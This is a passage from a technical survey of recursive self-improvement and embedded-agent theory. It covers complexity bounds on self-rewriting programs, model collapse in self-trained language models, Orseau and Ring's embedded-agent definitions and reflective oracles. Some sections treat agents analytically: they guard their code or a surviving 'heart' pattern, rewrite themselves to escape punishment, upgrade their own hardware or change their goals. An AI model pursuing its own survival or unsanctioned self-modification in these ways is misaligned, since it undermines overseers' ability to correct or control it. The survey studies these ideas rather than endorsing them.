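and $K(d)$ can be enormous. A single one-megabyte photograph can contain up to about 8 million bits, against the 29 bits from a million rewrites. McCabe considers the whole issue moot for this reason. Mahoney's own list of arguments in favour of RSI included the estimate that humans have about $10^7$ bits of genetic information but can learn about $10^9$ bits. On these figures, an adult could have learned a hundred times as much information as the genes supplied.

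A program needs outside data to learn facts about the world, such as how a hidden coin landed, and can't get them by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky argues that outside data helps much less with mathematics, because a closed program with unlimited memory could simulate every observation it might make, along with its own reactions. He considers the halting problem, where complexity does impose a limit. If a program correctly decides whether every program up to a certain size halts, that size can't exceed its own complexity plus a constant. The program would need more complexity to go further, but random bits would add complexity without helping it solve the problem. A light in the sky could signal the right answers, but the program would have to trust them without being able to check.

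### Predictors that learn every simple sequence

Shane Legg proved a similar limit for prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which Mahoney cited when he asked how simple a self-improving system could be. Legg asked whether a computable program could be as simple and general as Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. He says a program *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes in predicting it. By this lenient standard, a short program can learn a sequence that repeats the same billion random bits forever, because it can memorise the first billion bits and repeat them.

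Even so, no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. As in the proof that Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, one can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what a given predictor $p$ predicts. A program for this sequence consists of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so the sequence has complexity at most $K(p) + c$. Therefore, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have complexity of at least about $n$.

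Legg also showed that such predictors exist, with a complexity of about $n$ plus a logarithmic term. The predictor contains the number $h$ of programs up to $n$ bits long that print bits forever. After seeing $k$ bits of a sequence, it runs all programs up to $n$ bits long in parallel until $h$ of them have printed more than $k$ bits. Of these $h$ programs, it discards those that disagree with the data and predicts the next bit of the first remaining one in a fixed order. Programs that stop printing drop out as $k$ grows, and those that print wrong bits are eventually discarded, so the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes.

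It is difficult to find $h$, or to recognise a predictor that works. Legg proved that, for large enough $n$, a given formal system of mathematics cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$. The argument is the same as the proof that no program can compute $K$, except that the short program searches through proofs. If the system proved only true statements and could prove this for every $n$, the program could print a predictor far more complex than itself, which is impossible.

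Together, Legg's result and Mahoney's bound limit a predictor that rewrites itself in a closed system. If $P_1$ has a complexity of 10,000 bits, it cannot learn every sequence of complexity much above 10,000 bits. A million rewrites raise this limit by only about 29 bits, plus constants. Adding random bits would raise the limit further but would almost certainly not help the predictor reach it, because it needs specific bits, such as the value of $h$.

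### What the bound implies for Υ

Legg's theorem requires success on every sequence up to a certain complexity, while Υ is a weighted average. The consequences for Υ described here are inferred from these results, and neither Legg nor Mahoney proves them. Suppose an environment gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ for correctly predicting the $k$th bit of a sequence, and each bit is the opposite of what a given deterministic agent $\pi$ predicts. The agent gets no reward, while one that knew the sequence would get 1. The environment's complexity is at most about $K(\pi) + c$, so its weight is at least $2^{-K(\pi)-c}$, and $\pi$ must fall short of a perfect score by at least this much. If $K(\pi)$ is 1,000 bits and $c$ is 100, the unavoidable loss is only $2^{-1100}$, so the argument puts almost no limit on how high a simple program can score.

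A closed program can get arbitrarily close to the maximum Υ by rewriting itself, under the conventions that let a computer approach a policy's score from below. The program searches through finite tables of actions and computes a lower bound on each table's score. After every round of the search, it produces a successor that acts on the table with the highest lower bound so far and continues searching. For any margin, some finite table scores within that margin of the maximum, because rewards in the distant future add very little to the score. The search will eventually find such a table and establish that its score is high, so the successors' scores converge to the maximum. Even so, the complexity of the $n$th successor exceeds that of the first program by at most $K(n) + c$.

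This procedure would be hopelessly slow on any real computer, and nothing would show how close it had come. A new table could also have a lower true score than the one it replaced, because the program compares only their guaranteed minimums. Still, the example shows that the logarithmic bound on complexity doesn't prevent Υ from reaching its maximum. The obstacle to improvement is the computation needed to find a better program.

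### Wang's model of the search

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) studies how quickly such a search could go if a program could judge its successors perfectly. The model has a finite set of programs, each of which proposes other programs with fixed probabilities. If the proposed program scores better than the current one, the system switches to it. Otherwise, the current program tries again.

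A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program, so lower is better. In one of Wang's examples there are four programs, and $p_1$ is the best. $p_2$ proposes $p_1$ three times in four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. $p_3$ proposes each of the four with equal probability. It would need four steps on average if it could only reach $p_1$ directly, but it can also switch to $p_2$ on the way, which reduces the average to 8/3. $p_4$ can never propose $p_1$, but it proposes $p_2$ 58% of the time and so needs about 3.06 steps. A program can thus be valuable because of the successors it proposes, even if it rarely or never proposes the best program itself.

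Wang then ran simulations with up to $2^{20}$ programs, or about a million. The first program proposed all programs with equal probability, and each of the others proposed between 10 and 100 programs with random weights. The expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. With a million programs, all 100 runs reached the best one. If only the first program had proposed programs, finding the best one would have taken about a million attempts on average.

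The search is fast because it relies on a score that, as Wang acknowledges, takes longer to compute in advance than going through every program to find the best one. Each comparison of scores gives the system at most one bit of information, accept or reject, and picking out one program in a million takes about 20 bits. A number of steps logarithmic in the number of programs is therefore roughly the best possible, and achieving it requires every comparison to be informative. Wang suggests replacing the perfect score with a program's performance on design tasks, but does not test how the search would behave with a biased or noisy score.

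### Language models that train on their own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply limits on information to language models that train on their own output. Mahoney's bound does not cover this case directly, because sampling text from a model usually involves random choices. Zenil and colleagues rely on the *data-processing inequality*, which does allow them. Let $M$ be some unknown mechanism in the world, $D$ the data about it, $B$ any background knowledge, and $Y$ the output of a procedure that uses only $D$, $B$ and unrelated random numbers. Then

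$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B),$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Processing data cannot add information about the mechanism. Leonid Levin proved related results for algorithmic information.

Such a ceiling doesn't determine how much a limited program can extract from its data. In one of the paper's examples, the data is a list of digits, all 0 except for a single 1, and the unknown is the position of the 1. The full list contains the answer, but a program may have time to inspect only part of it. If the list has 1,024 digits, the answer contains 10 bits of information, and a program that inspects half the list gains 5.5 bits on average. With more time, it gains more from the same data. Zenil and colleagues conclude that we can't use the ceiling to tell which of two methods is better if both stay below it.

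Their case against self-training rests on the training objective instead. Language models learn by assigning high probability to the text in their training data. If a successor $R$ trains on samples from its predecessor $Q$, its expected loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R).$$

The first term, the entropy of $Q$, does not depend on the successor. The second measures how much $R$ differs from $Q$ and is zero only if they are the same, so the best successor by this standard is an exact copy.

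With a finite number of samples, the copy also gets worse. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each generation adopts the frequencies in $N$ samples from the previous one. Diversity, measured as the probability that two random draws differ, falls on average by a fraction $1/N$ each generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity remains after 1,000 generations. Researchers call this kind of degeneration *model collapse*. The calculation applies when new samples completely replace the old data, and Zenil and colleagues note that keeping old data or correcting the samples can prevent the loss.

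The current version of the paper corrects two claims that it calls too strong. One is that a model must keep getting at least some fixed minimum share of its training data from outside to avoid drifting away from reality. In a mathematical model without sampling error, let $\alpha_t$ be the outside share in generation $t$. The remaining fraction of the initial error is the product of all the factors $1-\alpha_t$ so far. If $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$, both the share and the error shrink towards zero, with only 1% of the initial error left after 99 generations. If the share shrinks faster, as $1/(t+2)^2$, the error never falls below half its initial value. Whether the error disappears therefore depends on the cumulative amount of correction.

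The other correction is that methods favouring short programs, including Zenil's own Coding Theorem Method, are still subject to the data-processing inequality and Levin's results. A preference for short programs adds no observations about the world, so it can only help a program with limited time find an explanation that fits the data it already has.

Zenil and colleagues also dispute the claim that training a language model to predict text makes it approximate Solomonoff's predictor. The training objective rewards matching the data and does not weight programs by length, although they accept that a network could learn to do so. They tested 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences from a class of 177,591 programs, and compared them with a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 needs at most $\log_2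 10$, or 3.32, more bits than the code to encode any sequence. After 24 symbols, the best model had needed 4.5 more bits than the code, and the median model 36.5 more.

This is good evidence against most of the models, some of which kept falling further behind on longer sequences. It is weaker evidence against the three best, whose deficit settled at 7 to 13 bits over 256 symbols. As Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight would behave the same way. A universal prior may well give the code a weight below 0.10, depending on the reference machine. For example, a weight of 1/8,192 would allow a deficit of 13 bits.

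Zenil and colleagues say in their subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near without symbolic model synthesis". They use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing them. A neural network that does this also counts, and they say that recent systems such as Fable and Astra use such methods. Their argument therefore rules out much less than the subtitle might suggest. It applies to a system that judges success only by agreement with its own output.

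A program can generate all its own training data and still improve if an independent evaluator checks the results. The rules of chess determine who won, a proof checker can reject an invalid proof no matter how confident the model is, and a timer shows whether a rewritten program runs faster. These evaluators stay fixed while the program changes. Zenil and colleagues consider open-ended self-improvement harder, because the system may also have to improve the evaluator and could then mistake agreement with itself for progress.

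## Measuring agents whose code is part of the environment

Υ scores an agent as if the agent were outside its environment. The agent needs no time to compute, and nothing in the environment can change its program, erase its memory or switch it off. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons.

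A real program runs on a computer that is part of the world. Time passes while it computes, other programs may overwrite its memory, and it stops if somebody cuts the power. Orseau and Ring argue in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't take this into account. They replace Υ with three successive definitions, each of which moves more of the agent into the environment.

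| Definition | What runs the program | What determines the next program | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Υ | An outside machine | Nothing, as the policy is fixed | None |
| Limited agent | An outside machine | The agent | $t$ steps per round, $l$ bits |
| Space-embedded agent | An outside machine | The environment, after the agent's proposal | None in the basic version |
| Space-time-embedded agent | The environment | The environment | $l$ bits at the start |

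All three build on a step-by-step formula for Υ. Let $h$ be the history so far and $\xi$ the weighted mixture of all environments. Then

$$V(\pi,h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\sum_o \xi(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[r+V(\pi,hao)\bigr].$$

The agent takes action $a$, the environment responds with an observation $o$ that includes a reward $r$, and the formula adds $r$ to the value of everything that follows. Υ is this value when the history is empty. The same policy $\pi$ appears on both sides of the formula because nothing in the model can change it.

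### Limits on time and memory

AIXI has the highest Υ, but a computer that tried to run it would compute forever and never act. In 1995, before Hutter defined AIXI, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that avoids this problem. *Bounded optimality* asks which program does best on a given machine, $M$:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_q p(q)\,u\bigl(h(\pi,q)\bigr).$$

Here $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run, $p(q)$ is the probability of environment $q$, and $u$ is the utility of the resulting history. In each round, the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the computation continues in the next round.

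Suppose the best action is worth 1, a rule of thumb 0.7 and the default action 0. A program that needs 0.03 seconds to find the best action succeeds in only one round out of three, so it averages 0.33 even if its late answers are correct. A program that uses the rule of thumb averages 0.7. On a machine three times as fast, the first program averages 1 and beats the second. Bounded optimality therefore ranks programs for a particular machine, while Υ would rank the slow program first on either machine.

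Orseau and Ring combine this standard with the universal prior. Their limited agent has $t$ computation steps per round and $l$ bits for its code and memory together. In round $k$, its program $\pi_k$ outputs both an action and the program for the next round:

$$V(\pi_k,h)=\sum_{a,\,\pi_{k+1}}\pi_k(a,\pi_{k+1}\mid o_{k-1})\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\gamma_k\,u(hao)+V(\pi_{k+1},hao)\bigr].$$

The world model $\rho$ can be a universal mixture, adjusted to reflect what the tester knows about the world. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights $\gamma_k$ add up to 1, so the weighted total utility is bounded, as total reward is under Legg and Hutter's cap.

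The successor $\pi_{k+1}$ now appears on the right-hand side, so a program's value depends on the successors it chooses. The program also sees only the latest observation. It has to write anything else it needs to remember into the next program, so learning even a single fact changes the program.

Faster or shorter code can now raise the score. Speed alone has no effect on Υ, but here a faster program could meet deadlines that a slower one would miss. If code and memory share a limit of 1,000 bits, shortening the code from 900 bits to 600 leaves 400 bits for memory instead of 100. The best program under this definition is computable, but no general procedure can find it. The equation also doesn't provide a way for an agent to recognise a good successor, by proof or otherwise.

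Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, treat time in a similar way. Their agent and environment are finite-state machines that change state simultaneously, and the environment keeps receiving the agent's last output while the agent computes. They define adaptation, the only one of their two kinds of improvement that Υ can measure, as finding a better action for the same situation, and self-improvement as finding the same action sooner.

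They also replace the weighted average with a worst case. An agent's *loss* in an environment is the best score any of the compared agents achieves there minus its own score. They look for the agent whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose the best scores in two environments are 10 and 6. An agent that scores 10 and 3 has a higher average than one that scores 8 and 4, but they would prefer the second agent because its largest loss is 2 rather than 3. This method needs no probabilities for the environments, but the tester still has to decide which ones to include.

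In a small simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues generated 500 random environments with five states each, and 100,000 random agents of each size. The smallest worst-case loss fell as the agents got more states, but each added state helped less than the one before. None of these agents rewrote themselves, so the result is not evidence that self-improvement helps.

### A program the environment can overwrite

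Orseau and Ring's second definition places the agent's code and memory where the environment can read and change them. The agent proposes its next program, $\pi'$, but the environment determines which program actually runs. Separate actions and observations are then unnecessary, because the agent can act by writing to the shared memory, and the environment can send it information in the same way. If $h$ is the record of all programs and proposals so far, including $\pi_k$, the value is

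$$V(\pi_k,h)=\sum_{\pi'}\pi_k(\pi')\sum_{\pi_{k+1}}\rho(\pi_{k+1}\mid h\pi')\,\bigl[\gamma_k\,u(h\pi'\pi_{k+1})+V(\pi_{k+1},h\pi'\pi_{k+1})\bigr].$$

Later rewards now depend on the program the environment returns, which may differ from the one the agent proposed. Suppose an agent can choose between two successors. The first would earn 0.8, but half the time the environment corrupts its code and it earns nothing. The second would earn 0.6, but it keeps a spare copy of its code and survives 95% of the time. The first is better for an agent whose code is safe, but for a space-embedded agent the expected reward is 0.40 with the first and 0.57 with the second.

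A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code, whereas AIXI can't because it assumes its own policy will stay in control. An environment could also offer the agent a reward for accepting a worse program, which Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit.

If the environment can write to the agent's memory, the agent's record of the past may be false. An abstract listed under the title *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) reports that it is hard to guarantee that memories are trustworthy, even with infinite computing power. A forged record can consist of exactly the same bits as a genuine one, so the agent can't tell them apart by computation alone. The abstract also reports that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

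### An environment that punishes one program

Orseau and Ring show that no embedded reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any program $\pi$, there is an environment that gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 in every round and gives every other program a reward of 1. The environment only has to compare the agent's code with a stored copy of $\pi$.

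Under Υ, an environment can respond only to an agent's actions, so two programs that behave identically always receive the same reward. This was true even in Leike and Hutter's environments, which could send an agent to "hell" for a wrong action. When the agent's code is part of the environment, a single unused instruction can determine whether the agent receives no reward or the maximum.

If the environment checked only the program currently running, an agent could escape punishment by adding such an instruction to itself. To punish the agent forever, the environment has to remember which program the agent started with, so that no later rewrite can help.

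The result rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but it implies little about average scores. An environment that singles out $\pi$ has to contain a description of $\pi$, so under a universal prior the environment's weight is roughly $2^{-K(\pi)}$. This is negligible if $K(\pi)$ is 1,000 bits. A simple rule, such as punishing every program whose code begins with a 1, would have much more weight, but so would the opposite rule.

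The result matters more for judging individual rewrites. Under Υ, a rewrite that leaves all of an agent's choices unchanged can't lower its score. That guarantee fails once the environment can read the code.

### A program the environment runs

An outside machine still runs the space-embedded agent's program and delivers the result immediately, however much computation it takes. In Orseau and Ring's third definition, the environment does this computation as well. Writing a proposal is then just another event in the environment, so they merge the agent's step and the environment's step into one. If $\pi_{1:k}$ is the sequence of states of the agent's part of the world up to round $k$, then

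$$V(\pi_{1:k-1})=\sum_{\pi_k}\rho(\pi_k\mid\pi_{1:k-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_k\,u(\pi_{1:k})+V(\pi_{1:k})\bigr].$$

The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ of at most $l$ bits with the highest value. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only at the start; the program can grow later if the environment has room. A time limit is unnecessary because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

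The agent can also improve its score by improving its hardware. If it gets its computer a better cooling system that makes the processor run faster, the benefit counts in the equation just as the benefit of more efficient code does.

The equation has no separate term for the agent's choices after the start, because the environment computes them all. The only choice is the programmers' selection of $\pi_1$, and the programmers are part of the environment too. The definition therefore doesn't require the agent to have a theory of its own computation. It ranks starting programs by their results, and the best one will reason about itself only as far as this is useful.

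### A pattern that has to survive

Orseau and Ring illustrate the third definition with a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rule. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, each cell is either live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The agent is a square of cells whose initial state the programmer chooses. If $l$ is 400 bits, the square is 20 by 20 cells.

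Part of the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while this pattern survives and 0 afterwards. The heart could be a two-by-two block of live cells. Each has three live neighbours, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes unless disturbed. But *gliders*, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy it.

Suppose an unprotected heart has a 1% chance of being hit in each step, so it survives for 100 steps on average. If the weights $\gamma_k$ are equal for the first 10,000 steps and zero afterwards, its score is about 0.01. A starting pattern that stops nine out of ten gliders reduces the risk to 0.1% and raises the score to about 0.1. If protecting the heart requires predicting the gliders, the best starting pattern will have to learn. But if the gliders always come from the same direction, a fixed barrier may be enough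 to get a high score without any intelligence.

The agent doesn't need to represent its goal. The programmer uses the utility function to choose the starting pattern, but no cell has to store the instruction "protect the heart".

Zimmermann and colleagues propose scoring agents by their probability of surviving forever, which avoids choosing weights. An insurance company has a reasonable chance of surviving forever if its reserves grow. In their example, the company starts with a capital of 1 and earns premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims average 0.2 and arrive every two units of time on average. The company has a 96% chance of never going bankrupt. But this score could not rank the two hearts above, because both face a constant risk and so have zero probability of surviving forever, even though one lasts ten times as long on average.

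### Where the agent ends, and what the world is like

The third definition identifies the agent only at the start. In the Game of Life, the heart may drift out of its original square, and the agent's cells soon mix with others. Orseau and Ring accept that after the first few steps, $\pi_k$ may be only a window on the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. This window could cover the whole grid, and the utility could be the number of live cells.

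This makes it harder to say which program is the successor. A tester could put the old and new versions in the same starting position and compare their values. But if the new version relies on tools that the old one built elsewhere in the world, this test would leave out those tools and underrate the new version.

Orseau and Ring present the equation as the precise goal of anyone trying to build general intelligence in our world, but they admit that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". Nobody has a complete model of the universe. A universal mixture can formally replace $\rho$, but the measure then depends on the reference machine again, and the problem is more serious than before. A known machine runs the limited agent's program, whereas in the third definition each world in the mixture can treat the initial bits differently. One world might run them as a program, another might run them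 in a different language, and a third might erase them.

The most fully embedded version seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. The equation specifies what a good starting program would achieve, but we can't use it to rank two actual programs without specifying a world and a utility function.

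### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, let the environment examine the agent but not change it. An *extended environment* receives the agent's policy as well as the history:

$$\mu(\pi,h)=\text{the next observation and reward}.$$

It can simulate the agent in a situation that never occurred and base the real agent's reward on the result. The simulation has no effect on the real agent's memory. An agent's score is then

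$$\Upsilon_{\text{ext}}(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}V^\pi_\mu,$$

where the sum covers all computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward stays between −1 and 1. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average, because rewards that depend on its hypothetical behaviour will otherwise often seem random.

They require an environment to respond in the same way to any two programs that implement the same policy. This excludes Orseau and Ring's environment, which can punish one program and reward another that behaves identically. But a policy includes the agent's responses to histories that its own choices would prevent. For example, one agent always takes action $a$. A second does the same, except that it would take $b$ if it had taken $b$ on its first move. Neither ever takes $b$, so they have the same Υ. An extended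 environment can simulate how each agent would respond to a history that begins with $b$, and reward only the first agent.

In an environment called Tempting Button, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In the other rooms, its action doesn't matter. The environment simulates what it would do if there were a button, then gives −1 if it would push it and +1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always pushes the button averages

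$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times(-1)=-0.5,$$

while one that never pushes it averages +0.5. Choosing at random between pushing and not pushing would give an average of 0.

Alexander and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, repeating the test with five random seeds. All four did worse than random choice:

| Algorithm | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
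| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

The algorithms learn from the consequences of their actions, and whenever they see a button, pushing it gives them a reward. They observe nothing in the other rooms that shows the rewards there depend on the same habit of pushing buttons.

Alexander and colleagues also devised a modification called the *reality check*. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken all the actions in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. A real history always passes the check, so in ordinary environments the modified agent behaves like the original.

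They tested this on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In one version, the agent also had to make a second choice at each step. It received a penalty if that choice differed from what a simulated copy would have chosen after the same history with every reward set to zero. In the other version, the simulated copy had half the agent's learning rate. They ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes, with ten random seeds. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions.

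The improvement doesn't require much self-knowledge. After a while, the simulated history usually contains an action that the copy would not have taken. From then on, the copy repeats its first action, and the real agent only has to learn to match it. The modified agent succeeds by making its simulations easy to predict, so a tester who simulates it in an impossible situation learns nothing about how the original algorithm would respond there.

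The experiments show that a rewrite can be an improvement even if it never changes what the agent does in an ordinary environment. Whether the reality check raises $\Upsilon_{\text{ext}}$ depends on the reference machine. Alexander and colleagues think it would on a natural machine, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what makes a machine natural, and that one could contrive environments that punish agents for freezing.

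### Agents that predict a world containing themselves

Recent work on embedded agents starts from the problem of prediction. AIXI can't treat itself as part of its environment, because it considers only environments that programs can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI that way. If an AIXI agent's environment contains another AIXI, the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment, so the usual guarantees that its predictions improve no longer apply. An agent has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment some initial weight.

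Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct solution, *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. They prove that even when each observation just repeats the agent's last action, there are uncomputable sequences of actions for which the predictor never becomes permanently confident of this rule, although AIXI's usual mixture learns it. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so they don't know whether it would fail in practice. The predictor does learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

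A more complete solution uses a *reflective oracle*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2015. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same device. One such program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle tosses a fair coin, which makes the probability exactly one half. An agent with access to this oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, partly because at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable.

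*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a pattern that covers only part of its data. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. The same pattern can defeat joint AIXI's predictor. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that uses the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle makes this a valid hypothesis, so the predictor already gives it some weight. If the hypothesis takes 50 bits to describe, the predictor's total log loss can never exceed the hypothesis's by more than 50 bits. The result is about prediction and does not provide a way to score actions.

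*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that act. Its agent considers *universes*, programs that generate both the agent's observations and its actions. The agent evaluates an action by working out what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. Its choices therefore count as evidence about which universe it is in.

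This can change which action looks best. Suppose an agent and a near-copy of it each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The agent gets more by not cooperating, whatever the copy does, so in standard game theory it should not cooperate. But if the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the copy will make the same choice, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from not cooperating.

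Meulemans and colleagues prove that a version of their agent based on reflective oracles has a grain of truth and can plan over an infinite future. But if a program never produces an answer, the oracle can arbitrarily assign the missing probability to either output. They therefore introduce another oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture that includes programs using the inductor itself. The inductor leaves the missing probability unassigned, but agents that use it must all share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

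Treating actions as evidence can also strengthen bad beliefs. Under Leike and Hutter's hostile prior, AIXI follows a poor policy because it expects to be punished for doing anything else. An embedded agent can believe that deviating from a policy is itself evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs make following that policy the agent's best response.

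Their agents are uncomputable, and all agents in a shared world have to use the same oracle. They list as an open problem how an embedded agent can safely change its own decision procedure or goals while staying aligned with the goals of its earlier version. Wyeth and Hutter point to a related gap in reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. It has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. It would gain nothing from making its own code faster, whereas under Orseau and Ring's definitions with limited computation, faster code can be a large advantage.

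## Grading degrees of self-modification

A program's behaviour does not reveal whether the program has rewritten itself. Suppose agent P edits its own code every night. A programmer can write a second agent, Q, whose code never changes. Q is an interpreter that keeps a copy of P's code in a data file, carries out the instructions in the file, and makes the same edits to the file that P would make to itself. P and Q choose the same actions after every history, so they have the same policy and the same Υ. No score that depends only on behaviour can therefore count P's rewrites or measure how deep they went.

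Denis called self-rewriting an illusion and used the Tower of Hanoi as an example. The puzzle is to move a pile of discs from one peg to another, and a short recursive program can solve it by keeping a list of pending moves in memory. Someone who looks only at the list sees instructions that keep changing while the machine carries them out. But the program that produces the list stays the same, so this observer is "watching the wrong program".

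### Limits that bring the difference back

The argument ignores the time that interpreting takes. In *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, Cook and Reckhow (1973) compared two model computers, one with a fixed program and one that stores its program in memory, where the program can edit itself. The first can simulate the second by holding the second's program in an array and interpreting one instruction at a time. Cook and Reckhow proved that this multiplies the running time by at most a constant.

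A constant-factor slowdown can still make an agent miss a deadline. Orseau and Ring's limited agent has a fixed number of steps per round. If the limit is 1,000 steps and the agent needs 500, it acts in time. Running it through an interpreter that takes ten steps for each of the agent's steps raises the total to 5,000, so it misses the deadline.

The slowdown multiplies when one interpreter runs inside another, so three layers of this kind make a program a thousand times slower. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* suggests avoiding this by having the interpreter translate the new program into its own machine language and then jump to the translation, so that the slowdown occurs only once. But the computer then runs newly written code directly, as it does when a program rewrites itself.

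Hardware can also make self-modification necessary. In Cook and Reckhow's stored-program machine, each instruction names a specific register, so a program that never changed could reach only the registers named in its text. To read a register whose number it has just calculated, the program writes that number into a later instruction and then executes it. On a machine that can look up a calculated address directly, the same program doesn't need to edit itself. Grading programs by their number of rewrites would therefore give a high grade, on the first machine, to a routine that only reads through a long list.

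Memory also affects how much a program gains from modifying itself. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied flowcharts whose operations are just symbols, such as A and B. Suppose ten instructions in a flowchart can each switch between two forms. A fixed flowchart can do the same job with a separate copy of each instruction for every combination of forms, which can take up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, copies of each. A fixed program with ordinary variables needs only ten two-valued variables to record which form each instruction is in.

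Reiter also describes a flowchart that adds one more copy of operation A to itself each time a test succeeds. When the test fails, the flowchart runs all the copies and stops, so five successes lead to six operations. No fixed flowchart without variables can do this, because it can't count arbitrarily high. The growing flowchart uses its own length as a counter. An ordinary program with a counter could compute the same thing, though, and Reiter notes that no form of self-modification enlarges the class of computable functions.

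The *emulation penalty*, an idea from an online discussion of self-modification, measures this overhead. It is the largest ratio, over all programs, of the time the agent's fastest emulation of a program takes to the time the program takes when run directly on the same machine. An agent that can write and run machine code has a penalty of 1. The guesses in the discussion are 10 to 100 for an agent restricted to a high-level language, and billions for one that has to emulate programs on an external paper tape. A person with enough paper could emulate any program, but we wouldn't say the person had become that program.

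This measures what an agent could turn itself into at full speed, so the grade reflects the agent's access to the machine rather than any change it actually makes. A simple computer virus that can write machine code gets the best possible grade, although it could not design a better version of itself. The largest ratio may also be infinite, for example if the slowdown grows with input length.

### Which part of the agent changes

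The simplest grading has two grades, non-modifying and self-modifying. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), each action consists of an ordinary action and a choice of policy for the next step. A policy is non-modifying if it always chooses itself, and self-modifying otherwise. This distinction is clear, but it puts a small correction in the same grade as a complete redesign.

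Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes four regimes by the deepest part that changes. Here they are applied to Legg and Hutter's agent that keeps a table of past rewards:

| Regime | What changes | In the table-keeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | It uses the table but has stopped updating it |
| Local | A low-level rule | It updates the entries in the table |
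| Structural | A control rule or a mechanism of change | It changes how it updates the entries |
| Evaluative | The criterion for judging changes | It changes the test that decides which updates to keep |

The local regime includes ordinary learning, in which the agent's policy stays the same. Koch's grading therefore starts lower than the strict definition of self-modification, which requires a change to the program.

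Koch distinguishes depth from self-knowledge. An agent can change its learning rule without having any internal description of it, or describe the rule accurately without being able to change it. Koch calls a modification *reflexive* only if the agent's description of itself helps cause the change.

The grade also depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the system. If an outside program trains a language model, the model has not modified itself. If the tester treats the model and the training program as one system, the same training can count as self-modification. Koch requires the tester to state the boundary, and points out that widening it changes which system is being studied but gives the original model no new ability.

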